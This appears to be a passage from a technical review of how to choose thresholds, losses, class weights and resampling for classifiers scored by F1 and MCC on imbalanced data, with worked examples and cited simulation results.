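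Suppose a model has learned nothing and gives every case the base rate b. Lipton and colleagues proved that, oddly, labelling every case positive is the best such a model can do for F1, however rare the positives are. This yields an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). The best threshold is half of that, b/(1 + b), which is less than b, so every case is above it.

### The best threshold for MCC

The best threshold for MCC has no formula as simple as half the maximum F1, but Holzmann and Klar give an equation that it must satisfy. They set the threshold on a density ratio instead of a probability. A ratio of 5 means that a case's features are five times as common among positives as among negatives.

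Let u be recall and v the share of negatives that the model leaves alone. For a score M, such as MCC, the best threshold δ on the density ratio satisfies:

δ = (∂M/∂v) / (∂M/∂u)

The numerator is how fast M rises with v, and the denominator is how fast it rises with u. Lowering the threshold slightly gives a few more cases a positive label. Their features are δ times as common among positives as among negatives, so u gains δ times as much as v loses. At the best threshold, the resulting gain and loss in M must cancel, which gives the equation. It is called a fixed-point equation because u and v on the right depend on δ.

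With π for the base rate, the equation for MCC becomes:

δ = [1 − u + (2u − 1)(v − π(u + v − 1))] / [2v(1 − v) + π(2v − 1)(u + v − 1)]

A second formula converts δ into a threshold t on the probability:

t = πδ / (πδ + 1 − π)

In the example of 100 cases, π = 0.1, u = 0.8 and v = 78/90, so δ = 0.68/0.28 = 2.43 and the MCC threshold is t = 0.21. This is lower than the F1 threshold of 0.27, but both thresholds give the same labels.

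The two formulas combine into one that is easier to interpret. If g is the share of all cases that the model labels positive, then:

t = π + MCC × (1/2 − g) × √(π(1 − π) / (g(1 − g)))

In the example, the MCC threshold is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.21. As long as the model labels fewer than half of the cases positive, the threshold is the base rate plus an amount that grows with the MCC. When positives are rare and the model labels about as many cases positive as there are positives, the threshold is close to half the MCC, much as the F1 threshold is half the F1.

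Holzmann and Klar computed the best MCC thresholds in a simulation of 100,000 cases with two features. The features followed a bell curve (Gaussian distribution) in each class, with the same shape but different centres. Logistic regression is the correct model for such data, so poor probabilities do not explain the results. The last column below gives the MCC at a threshold of 0.5, calculated from their formulas for these curves.

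| Base rate | Best threshold on probability | Same threshold as a density ratio | Best MCC | MCC at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.426 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.358 | 5.0 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.267 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2.5% | 0.242 | 12.5 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.166 | 19.7 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

At a base rate of 30%, using a threshold of 0.5 instead of the best one barely lowers MCC. At 1%, it lowers MCC by about a fifth. F1 drops more, from 0.32 at the best threshold of 0.16 to 0.17 at 0.5, for the same curves and 1% base rate.

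As the positive class becomes rarer, the best probability threshold falls, but the density ratio needed for a positive label rises more than tenfold, so the model finds a smaller share of the positives. The threshold and the density ratio move in opposite directions because a rarer class starts from a lower probability. At a base rate of 1%, a case needs a density ratio of 99 to reach a probability of 0.5.

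A solution of the fixed-point equation does not always maximize the score. Holzmann and Klar show that for Yule's Q, another score built from the confusion matrix, the equation has a solution at δ = 1 in the bell-curve setting, but that solution is the worst threshold. In practice, computing the score at every candidate threshold is safer than solving the equation.

### Why good probabilities and a tuned threshold can be enough

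A defender of cross-entropy can argue that the loss does not cause these problems. In the opening example, the probabilities were perfect and only the threshold was wrong. Lower loss might lead to better decisions if developers always used a plug-in rule, which estimates probabilities first and then chooses the threshold that suits the score. A series of theorems supports this argument.

*Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies scores that are ratios of two weighted sums of TP, FP, FN and TN. It shows that the best classifier for any such score applies a single threshold to the true probability, and it gives a formula for that threshold. The table applies the formula to several scores, including F2 (a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall) and balanced accuracy (the average of u and v).

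| Score | Best threshold on the true probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | one half | 0.5 |
| Precision | the best precision | 0.4 |
| F1 | half the best F1 | 0.27 |
| F2 | a fifth of the best F2 | 0.13 |
| Balanced accuracy | the base rate | 0.1 |
| Recall | zero | 0 |

The same probabilities work for all six scores, and only the threshold differs. To check the formula, Koyejo and colleagues simulated populations with ten kinds of case and tried all 1,024 ways of labelling them. The best labelling matched the one the formula gave.

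They then proved that the plug-in rule works with estimated probabilities. The developer splits the data in two, fits a model to one part with a loss such as cross-entropy, and picks the threshold that scores highest on the other part. If the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, the score converges to the best any classifier could achieve, a property statisticians call consistency.

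MCC has a square root in its denominator, so it falls outside this family. Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal, in *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, proved consistency for a different one, also in 2014. It contains every continuous score that rises with both u and v, as MCC does whenever the model uses both labels. Their proof splits the shortfall from the best possible score into three parts:

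- the loss from applying the ideal threshold to estimated instead of true probabilities
- the loss from tuning the threshold on a sample
- the difference between the score on that sample and the score on the whole population

Each part shrinks to zero as the data grow, so the total does too.

This result requires the true probabilities to vary continuously, with no large group of cases sharing the same value. Their small example, also discussed by Yan, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) in *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics*, shows what can go wrong otherwise. A quarter of the cases have probability 0.49, half have 0.50 and a quarter have 0.51. The score is the harmonic mean of u and v. Labelling only the middle group as positive gives a score of 0.50, while labelling the top group alone, or the top two groups, gives 0.38, so no threshold produces the best fixed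 labelling.

Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, removed the restriction by letting the classifier randomly label cases exactly at the threshold. In this example, labelling the top group and a random half of the middle group positive scores 0.505, higher than any fixed labelling. Their theorem requires no assumptions about the data and covers any score that never falls when the classifier corrects a mistake. They name MCC as one such score.

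Yan and colleagues showed that the gap between a plug-in rule's score and the best score, and how fast that gap closes, depend on the error in the probabilities, the error in the threshold, and how many cases lie close to the threshold, where small errors can change labels. An earlier paper, *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (Yan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2016), found that with logistic regression the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

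Together, these theorems are a good answer to the claim that cross-entropy is the wrong loss for F1 and MCC, because they show that minimizing it need not conflict with maximizing either score when the model learns the true probabilities. They don't show that every reduction in loss before that point raises the score. In the previous section, model C had a lower loss than model A but also a lower best F1, and both models were far from the true probabilities of individual cases.

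### What the theorems assume

The probabilities must be accurate, except that for F1, Ye and colleagues proved that a score only needs to put the cases in the same order as the true probabilities if the developer tunes the threshold. A badly calibrated model can therefore still reach the best F1, but one that ranks cases wrongly may not. In *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) object that consistency guarantees assume unlimited data and unrestricted models, whereas real models often cannot represent the true probabilities.

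A rare class can also require a great deal of data. Ye and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a classifier's F1 on a sample and its F1 on the population. For large samples, the bound is proportional to 1/(b√n), where b is the base rate and n is the number of cases. If the base rate is ten times lower, keeping the bound the same takes a hundred times as many cases, which include ten times as many positives. The bound is too loose for planning a study, since at a base rate of 10% it would take about 14 million cases to guarantee a gap below 0.05 with 95% confidence. But it suggests that the number of cases alone is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough.

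Finally, the base rate must stay the same. Narasimhan and colleagues assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. In the bell-curve simulation, a threshold tuned for MCC at a base rate of 30% gives an MCC of 0.21 when the base rate is 1%, while the best threshold for that rate gives about 0.32.

If only the base rate has changed, and positives and negatives each look as they did before, the developer can correct the probabilities by multiplying each case's odds, p/(1 − p), by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old base-rate odds. The threshold also needs retuning, because keeping the old threshold of 0.426 on the corrected probabilities would give an MCC of 0.27.

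### The winner's curse

When a developer tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best, that threshold's high score is partly due to luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. They argue that F1 is especially prone to it, and demonstrate this with a model whose scores are unrelated to the labels.

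The best policy for such a model is to label every case positive, for an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). Suppose instead that the developer sets the threshold so high that only the top-scoring case gets a positive label. With probability b, that case happens to be positive. If the rest of the sample contains bn positives, then A = bn + 1 and L = 1, so F1 is 2/(bn + 2). The high threshold looks better than the best policy when:

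2/(bn + 2) > 2b/(1 + b)

1 + b > b²n + 2b

n < (1 − b)/b²

| Base rate | Limit on the number of cases | Positives at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 999 |

Below the limit, adding cases doesn't make this mistake less likely. In the TensorFlow fraud data, with a base rate of 0.17%, the limit is about 334,500 cases, more than the 284,807 in the whole dataset.

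Even when b is small, tuning can easily be misled, because a lucky result can occur at many thresholds besides the one that labels only the top case positive. Suppose 100,000 cases include 100 positives. Labelling everything positive gives an F1 of 0.002, and any threshold that labels 900 cases or fewer as positive can beat this with a single true positive. At least one positive falls among the top 900 by chance in about 59% of samples, and in those samples tuning rejects the best threshold, which labels everything positive.

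For each of several base rates, Lipton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a million cases. As the base rate fell, the tuned threshold went from labelling almost every case positive to labelling almost none positive. A wrong threshold is much less of a risk when tuning for accuracy, because the chance of choosing one falls exponentially as the number of cases grows, whatever the base rate.

Useful models have a milder form of the problem than a useless model does. Holzmann and Klar repeated their bell-curve simulation 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, with a base rate of 2.5%. Each time they fitted the model, tuned the threshold for MCC and recorded the MCC, all on the same sample.

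| Cases | Positives, about | Average tuned MCC | Threshold, average ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 0.525 | 0.27 ± 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.464 | 0.27 ± 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 0.433 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |
| 32,000 | 800 | 0.422 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| 128,000 | 3,200 | 0.418 | 0.24 ± 0.03 |

With 12 positives, the tuned MCC is on average about 0.11 too high, though some of this may come from fitting the model to the same cases. The thresholds also vary widely, but this may lower the true MCC only slightly. If the probabilities are right, the true MCC is 0.40 at a threshold of 0.13 and 0.39 at a threshold of 0.41, one standard deviation either side of the average, compared with 0.41 at the best threshold. Yan and colleagues noted in 2016 that scores can be very flat around their best threshold. This makes the best threshold hard to locate, but it also means that small errors in the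 threshold have little effect on the score. Reporting the tuned score as the model's performance on new cases is a more serious mistake. A developer can avoid it by computing the final score on cases not used for fitting or tuning.

One can also choose the labels without tuning on known outcomes. If the probabilities are calibrated and the cases are independent, the probabilities alone determine the expected F1 for each possible number of positive labels. Ye and colleagues devised an algorithm that computes this for tens of thousands of cases in seconds. In their experiments, it seemed to handle rare classes in small datasets better than a tuned threshold when the model was good. Tuning was more robust when the model had the wrong form, because it relies on observed outcomes rather than the model's probabilities.

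## What class imbalance does to training, and whether weighting the rare class helps

Tuning the threshold changes a model's decisions without changing the model. Another common response to a rare class is weighted training, which multiplies the loss on every positive case by a constant such as 99 so that errors on positives count for more. Whether this helps depends on how the shortage of positives has affected the model. The shortage lowers the correct probability that a case is positive, lets the negatives dominate the start of training, and leaves little evidence about what positives look like.

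### Three effects of a rare class

Suppose a training set has 1,000 cases, 10 of them positive. As in the bell-curve simulation, the low base rate π lowers every correct probability, because the odds that a case is positive are its density ratio times π/(1 − π). A density ratio of 20 gives a probability of 0.95 when half of all cases are positive, but only 0.17 when 1% are. The features are equally informative in both settings, so lowering the threshold fully corrects this effect.

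The negatives dominate mostly early in training. An untrained model outputs about 0.5 for every case. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, so the slopes total about 495 for the 990 negatives and about −5 for the 10 positives. The first steps therefore lower nearly every output, whatever the features. Once the model outputs 0.01 for every case, the totals are 9.9 and −9.9, which cancel, and the 10 positives account for 82% of the loss. Negatives can still outweigh positives later if the model overstates the risk of many easy negatives, as model A did in the earlier example.

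The lack of evidence about positives is harder to fix. To learn which features matter, a model has to compare positives with negatives, and the simplest comparison is the difference between the two averages of a feature. If the feature has variance σ² in each class, and there are n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the variance of that difference is:

σ² (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

If examples are independent and each class has variance σ², the estimated difference between the class means has variance σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, this is 0.101σ². Doubling the negatives barely lowers it, to 0.1005σ², while doubling the positives cuts it to 0.051σ². Counting each positive 99 times doesn't change the estimate, because the average of the 10 positives stays the same. Moving the threshold doesn't reduce the variance either. A developer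 needs more positives, or a model that has already learned useful features from other data.

### What a weight does to the ideal prediction

Suppose that a share q of the cases with some given features is positive, and that the developer multiplies the loss on positives by w. If the model outputs p for these cases, the expected loss per case is:

L(p) = −wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Dividing by the constant wq + 1 − q doesn't move the minimum. It turns the formula into ordinary cross-entropy, with q replaced by:

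q′ = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the true probability, so the weighted loss is lowest at p = q′. With w = 99 and q = 0.01, the best output is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.99) = 0.5. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any number of classes and any strictly proper loss.

In the ideal case, weighting the rare class by w multiplies the odds by w, so q′/(1 − q′) = w × q/(1 − q). Every logit rises by ln w, which is about 4.6 for a weight of 99. The cases keep their order, so the best F1 and MCC that any threshold can reach stay the same. Weighting therefore only moves the threshold, and using 0.5 on the weighted outputs gives the same labels as using 1/(1 + w) on the true probabilities.

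It may also move it to the wrong place. Developers often choose weights in inverse proportion to class frequency, so that w = (1 − π)/π. The effective threshold is then the base rate, which is best for balanced accuracy but usually too low for F1. Since the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1, the matching weight is:

w = 2/(best F1) − 1

In the bell-curve simulation from the previous section, the best F1 at a base rate of 1% is 0.32, so the matching weight is about 5, not 99. The table, calculated from the formulas for those curves, shows the results of ideal training with each weight when cases are labelled using a cutoff of 0.5.

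| Weight on positives | Equivalent threshold without weights | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Full inverse-frequency weighting gives a worse F1 and MCC here than no weighting at all, because 95% of its alarms are false.

The relative cost of the two kinds of error is a better reason for choosing a class weight than the rarity of the class. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 20 positives and 80 negatives, in which one model labels everything negative and another finds 15 positives but raises 30 false alarms. If a missed positive costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the first model's errors cost 180 units and the second's cost 75. If the two errors cost the same,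 the totals are 20 and 35, although the positives are just as rare. Correcting the imbalance only because positives are rare would then raise the total cost.

### Resampling and logit adjustment

Oversampling repeats positive cases in the training data. Including each one 99 times gives the same total loss as weighting it by 99. Undersampling discards negatives at random. Keeping one in 99 also multiplies the odds by 99, but it loses information. In the set of 1,000 cases, it leaves 10 negatives, which raises the variance in the earlier formula from 0.101σ² to 0.2σ².

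A developer who knows the weight or the sampling rate can undo the shift by dividing the odds by w, much like the earlier correction for a changed base rate. With w = 99, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.01 again. Without this step, the probabilities are far too high. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) showed this for logistic regression, using simulations and a case study on diagnosing ovarian cancer. The study tested random oversampling, random undersampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. Models trained with each of these methods strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome, and none ranked patients better than a model trained on the original data. The corrections did improve the balance between recall and the share of negatives correctly classified, but moving the threshold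 achieved much the same.

*Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes later simulations by Carriero and colleagues that went beyond logistic regression to several machine-learning algorithms. Models trained without correction were consistently as well calibrated as those trained on resampled data, or better. Whether resampling ever improves the ranking of patients is a separate question. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a 2025 review protocol, sets out a plan to pool the clinical studies published between 2009 and 2024 and check whether the answer depends on sample size, type of model or degree of imbalance.

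Logit adjustment (Menon et al., 2021) builds the shift into the loss in another way. With two classes, the developer adds the constant c = ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the base rate, to every logit z during training and drops it afterwards. At the minimum of the loss, z + c equals the true log-odds, so z is the log of the density ratio. Labelling a case positive when z is above 0 is therefore the same as using the base rate as the threshold. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong prove in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) that multiplying c by any factor other than 1 removes the guarantee of reaching the best balanced accuracy.

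Logit adjustment closely resembles threshold tuning. The last layer of a network usually has its own trainable constant, so adding c only changes that constant's starting value. Apart from the starting value and any penalty on the constant, the network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, and the developer then lowers the threshold.

### Why weights can fade during long training

These formulas describe a model that reaches the true probabilities. A large network can instead separate its training data perfectly, and its logits then keep growing. A small example shows what this does to a weight. Suppose that all positives have a feature value of x = 1, all negatives have x = −1, and there are 99 negatives for each positive. The model's logit is ax + b. For a given large a, the best b balances the pull of the two classes:

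w e^(−(a + b)) = 99 e^(−(a − b))

b = ½ ln(w/99)

The boundary lies where ax + b = 0, which is at x = ln(99/w)/(2a). With a weight of w = 99, it stays in the middle, at x = 0, throughout training. Without weights (w = 1), it starts too close to the positives and approaches the middle as a grows, moving from x = 0.46 when a = 5 to x = 0.23 when a = 10. This is slow because a grows only like the logarithm of the number of training steps.

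Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that the same thing happens in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 17 weights from 1/256 to 256. The weights strongly affected the early predictions. After 1,000 epochs, however, the share of test images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weight. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while networks with the same weight but different random starting points agreed on 78%. (The first figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, so the comparison is rough.)

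Removing images of one class from the training set shifted the predictions towards the other class, and weighting did not reverse this. The network's final decision boundary depended on which images it had seen and hardly at all on their weights.

Class weights keep part of their effect when training includes an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights inside the network and stops the logits from growing without bound. The influence of a class weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, which Byrd and Lipton consider a poor way to control it. Class weights can also matter a great deal in an ordinary short training run, because their effect can take far longer to fade. Developers typically train the language model BERT for three or four epochs on a new task, but with extreme class weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

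Later work mostly supports this account. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a margin-based theory of it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect of weighting also faded on CIFAR-10, but persisted for a linear model on data it could not separate. An L2 penalty did not restore the effect when the classes were imbalanced, so that remedy looks less reliable than it did in 2018. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones, and studies weighting when only a network's last layer is retrained, where it should still work.

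If weights matter mainly at the start, they might still help a network learn about rare classes sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, tested this on handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each of two common classes and 10 for each of two rare ones. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the network learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the rare classes from each other only by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it improved on all three distinctions together and did well by step 70.

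They explain the order with a simplified network trained on squared error. The time it needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly that distinction shows up in the training labels. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, distinctions among the common classes are about √R times as strong as those among the rare ones. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size removes most of this difference. At the end of training, the weighted and unweighted networks are the same.

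This is a good reason to use weights when training must stop early, but it applies less clearly to two classes. With two classes, the simplified network has only one distinction to learn, positive against negative, so weights can't change the order in which it learns distinctions.

### Weighting during training or afterwards

A developer can test whether weighting helps a model learn by training one model with weights and another without, then using the formula for q′ to convert the unweighted model's outputs. In the ideal case the two give identical outputs, so any difference reflects what the models have learned or how well their training worked.

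Autor and colleagues ran this test by training a 121-layer network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and fine-tuning a vision transformer (a more recent type of image network) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most of the tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of every other class. In another X-ray test, they weighted every class by its inverse frequency. They rescaled the weights so that a model that used only the class frequencies to predict would have the same expected loss with or without them. They repeated each test five times.

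They compared the two methods on weighted loss, which weighted training minimises, and on a utility score that sums the class weights of the correct labels. The table gives the averages over the five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Share of data | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
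| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (fluid or other matter in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | – | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

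Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in every row. For pneumonia, the loss fell by 7% and utility rose by 5.8%. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best weighted run. Utility improved less than loss did, and it didn't improve for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

Autor and colleagues picked the best epoch of each run using the test data, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods. For pneumonia the choice of epoch doesn't affect the ranking, because the adjusted model had the lower loss at every epoch in every run. These tasks had between 10 and 100 classes, which is a more serious limit on applying the results to binary classifiers. In earlier work, three of the four researchers, Caplin, Martin and Marx, treated pneumonia as a two-class problem and found a small but statistically significant effect in the same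 direction.

### Is weighting bad for learning?

Autor and colleagues explain their result by separating the incentive to choose the right output given what the model has learned from the incentive to learn to tell cases apart. For a network, "incentive" means only the shape of the loss. Weighting the rare class leads the model to choose the right output, since it moves the output to q′. But with a weight of 99, the output is 0.92 for a true probability of 0.1 and 0.99 for a true probability of 0.5. Learning to tell such cases apart hardly changes the output, so it does little to lower the loss.

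A short calculation shows how far this argument goes. For two classes, let R(q) be the loss that remains when the model gives the best possible output for a group of cases with true probability q:

R(q) = −wq ln q′ − (1 − q) ln(1 − q′)

If the model learns to split the group into riskier and safer cases, the average loss falls, and it falls more where the curve R bends more sharply. The size of the bend is the second derivative without its minus sign:

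−R″(q) = [1 / (q(1 − q))] × [w / (wq + 1 − q)]

The first factor is the bend without weights, so the second is the effect of weighting. For w = 99, the second factor is 50 at q = 0.01, 9.2 at q = 0.1 and 2.0 at q = 0.5. The overall scale matters little, because developers rescale the loss or the step size. With weighting, small differences near 0.5 count one twenty-fifth as much, relative to those near 0.01, as they did without it.

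Weighting therefore redirects learning towards low-probability cases rather than simply weakening it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted loss is steeper at extreme probabilities, and nearly all cases in the pneumonia data are at the low end. The true probabilities average 0.003, so at most 3% of the X-rays can have a probability of 0.1 or more. With a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the decision is in doubt for cases near 0.01, which are also at the low end, so it is not obvious that a loss with this emphasis should teach the network less of what matters.

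Noise is another possible explanation. The training set has only about 190 pneumonia images, and with a weight of 99 they count as much as 19,000 others, so the network may fit their accidental features. Autor and colleagues consider a related argument, that weighted estimates are less precise than unweighted ones. They object that unweighted training should then do better even without adjusting its outputs, and it doesn't. But the unadjusted outputs are probabilities for the wrong weights, so they would do badly on weighted loss however much the network had learned. The CIFAR results are better evidence that noise isn't the full explanation, because cats are as common there as every other class.

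Poor calibration could also explain part of the gap. Nobody recalibrated the weighted models before the comparison, so their higher loss may include calibration error. Comparing the refinement error (the loss that remains after ideal recalibration) of the weighted and unweighted models would show whether the weighted ones had learned less. The experiments are good evidence for training without weights and adjusting afterwards, but the proposed reason is still a hypothesis.

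Adjusting afterwards is also more practical, because a weighted model has to be retrained or converted back whenever the costs change.

### Losses that do more than move the threshold

The best case for changing the loss comes from methods that adjust the margins, meaning how far the boundary must lie from each class. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, propose a loss called IMMAX, which divides the logit by a different constant for each class:

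Loss on a positive = ln(1 + e^(−z/α))

Loss on a negative = ln(1 + e^(z/(1 − α)))

In the example with classes at x = 1 and x = −1, the boundary under this loss settles at x = 1 − 2α. A class weight adds a constant to the logits, which matters less as they grow, while dividing the logits has a lasting effect because the change is proportional to their size.

The right value of α depends on the goal, and different scores can require opposite corrections for the same imbalance. For accuracy, *Balancing the Scales* derives margins proportional to the cube root of class size. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, this places the boundary 0.36 from the positives and 1.64 from the negatives. An earlier analysis by Cao and colleagues, which gave both classes equal importance, places it 1.52 from the positives and 0.48 from the negatives.

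In tests on three image datasets, with the largest class 10 to 200 times the size of the smallest, IMMAX raised accuracy over cross-entropy by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, while class weighting lowered it by 1.6 to 13.6 points. Weighting is expected to lower accuracy because it moves the decision away from the best one for accuracy. When the probabilities are correct, the default decision already gives the best accuracy, so IMMAX must be making up for errors in what the network learned.

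Cortes, Mohri and Zhong tested losses for balanced error, the average of the error rates in each class. They introduced two families of losses, GLA, which extends logit adjustment, and GCA, which combines class weights with a separate margin for each class. The table shows their results on data where class sizes shrink gradually and the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. It gives averages per class, converted from the totals they reported.

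| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.5% | 53.5% |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 28.0% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| Logit adjustment | 22.3% | 56.2% | 51.4% |
| GCA | 21.9% | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| GLA | 20.7% | 53.7% | 50.4% |

Class weighting gave worse balanced error than plain cross-entropy here, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons across all settings, even though it should improve that score. The networks trained for 200 epochs, so a likely reason is that the effect of weighting faded during training, as Byrd and Lipton described. Logit adjustment beat cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons.

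The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, training on cross-entropy and adjusting the decision threshold afterwards. Logit adjustment is a close substitute and accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and GLA in the table, so most of the improvement probably doesn't require a new loss. The remaining one to two and a half points are evidence that changing the loss can improve results beyond what moving the threshold can, at least for balanced error with many classes.

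## When a tuned threshold is not enough: limited models and training on the score itself

Tuning the threshold works when a model has learned the true probabilities, or at least their order. Some models are too simple to learn these probabilities, however much data they are trained on. Minimising cross-entropy then gives the best average fit over all cases, while F1 depends on how well the model orders the cases near one boundary. If the best average fit gets that order wrong, changing the threshold cannot correct it. A developer can instead search for the model with the best F1, or train on a smooth version of F1 or MCC.

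### How a limited model can learn the wrong distinction

Suppose 100 card payments include 10 frauds, and a model can use only one yes-or-no feature to predict the probability of fraud. It can use whether the payment is unusually large or whether the customer made it online.

| | Size question | Online question |
|---|---|---|
| Payments with answer "yes" | 9, including 5 frauds | 50, including 10 frauds |
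| Payments with answer "no" | 91, including 5 frauds | 50, with no frauds |
| Lowest cross-entropy | 0.255 | 0.250 |
| Best F1 at any threshold | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The size question gives the same predictions as model C from the earlier example, and the online question gives the same predictions as the model that assigned half of the data zero probability of being positive. As before, the online question has the better cross-entropy and the size question has the better F1. Once training has selected the online question, no threshold can raise the model's F1 above 0.33. A more flexible model would avoid the conflict. If all nine large payments were online, a model that could use both questions would reach a cross-entropy of 0.214 and an F1 of 0.53.

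Logistic regression has a similar limit. With two features, its boundary is a straight line, and changing the threshold shifts the line without changing its slope. In a simulation by Mao and colleagues, the best line for F0.5, a version of F1 that favours precision, was not parallel to the line an ordinary linear classifier had learned, so no threshold could produce it.

*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) presents a synthetic dataset called Galaxy on which logistic regression fails badly. The dataset has two features and four clusters of cases.

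| Cluster | Share of all cases | Share of the cluster that is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 0% |

The best rule labels clusters 1 and 3 positive, which gave an F1 of 67.5% in a sample of 100,000 cases. A horizontal line separates these two clusters from the others, so a linear model can apply this rule. Yet the best logistic regression reached only 56.5%, less than the 62% or so from labelling cluster 1 alone positive. Clusters 1 and 2 contain the same number of positives, and cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities in both, as well as in the huge cluster 4. For F1, the model only has to put cluster 2 on the negative side.

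Two support vector machines did reach 67.5%, one with class weights and the other trained on a bound on F1. These are linear classifiers whose usual loss is zero for any case far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so easy cases stop influencing the fit. Both also needed a tuned threshold, since no method without one exceeded 58.0%.

The consistency theorems for the plug-in rule do not cover such failures, because they assume that training can approach the lowest loss any function can reach. A linear model may never get near that loss. Mao and colleagues therefore use a stricter property, consistency within a restricted set of models. It requires that a model whose loss is close to the lowest in the set also has a score close to the best in the set. Cross-entropy lacks this property for F1 when the set contains only one-question models. The model that asks the online question has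 the lowest loss in the set, but its F1 is 0.19 below the best.

### Turning F1 into a search over costs

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues showed that maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising a weighted count of errors, for any dataset and any set of models. Let A again be the number of actual positives, so that TP = A − FN. To find out whether a model reaches some target f, rearrange the formula for F1:

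2(A − FN) / (2A − FN + FP) ≥ f

2A − 2FN ≥ 2Af − f·FN + f·FP

(1 − f/2)·FN + (f/2)·FP ≤ A(1 − f)

The left side is a weighted sum of errors, with weight 1 − f/2 for each missed positive and f/2 for each false alarm. A target can be met if some model in the set keeps this sum at or below A(1 − f).

In the payment example, an F1 target of 0.5 allows a weighted error of up to 5. The size question misses 5 frauds and raises 4 false alarms, which gives a weighted error of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75, so the target is reachable. A target of 0.6 allows only 4, and the lowest weighted error of any option at that target is 4.7. The best F1 is therefore between 0.5 and 0.6.

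When f equals the best F1 in the set, the model with the lowest cost also has the best F1. A missed positive then counts 2/f − 1 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio equals the matching weight in the previous section, but deriving it here does not require the true probabilities assumed there. Since nobody knows the best F1 in advance, Puthiya Parambath and colleagues train a separate model for each of a range of cost ratios and keep the one with the highest F1 on held-out data.

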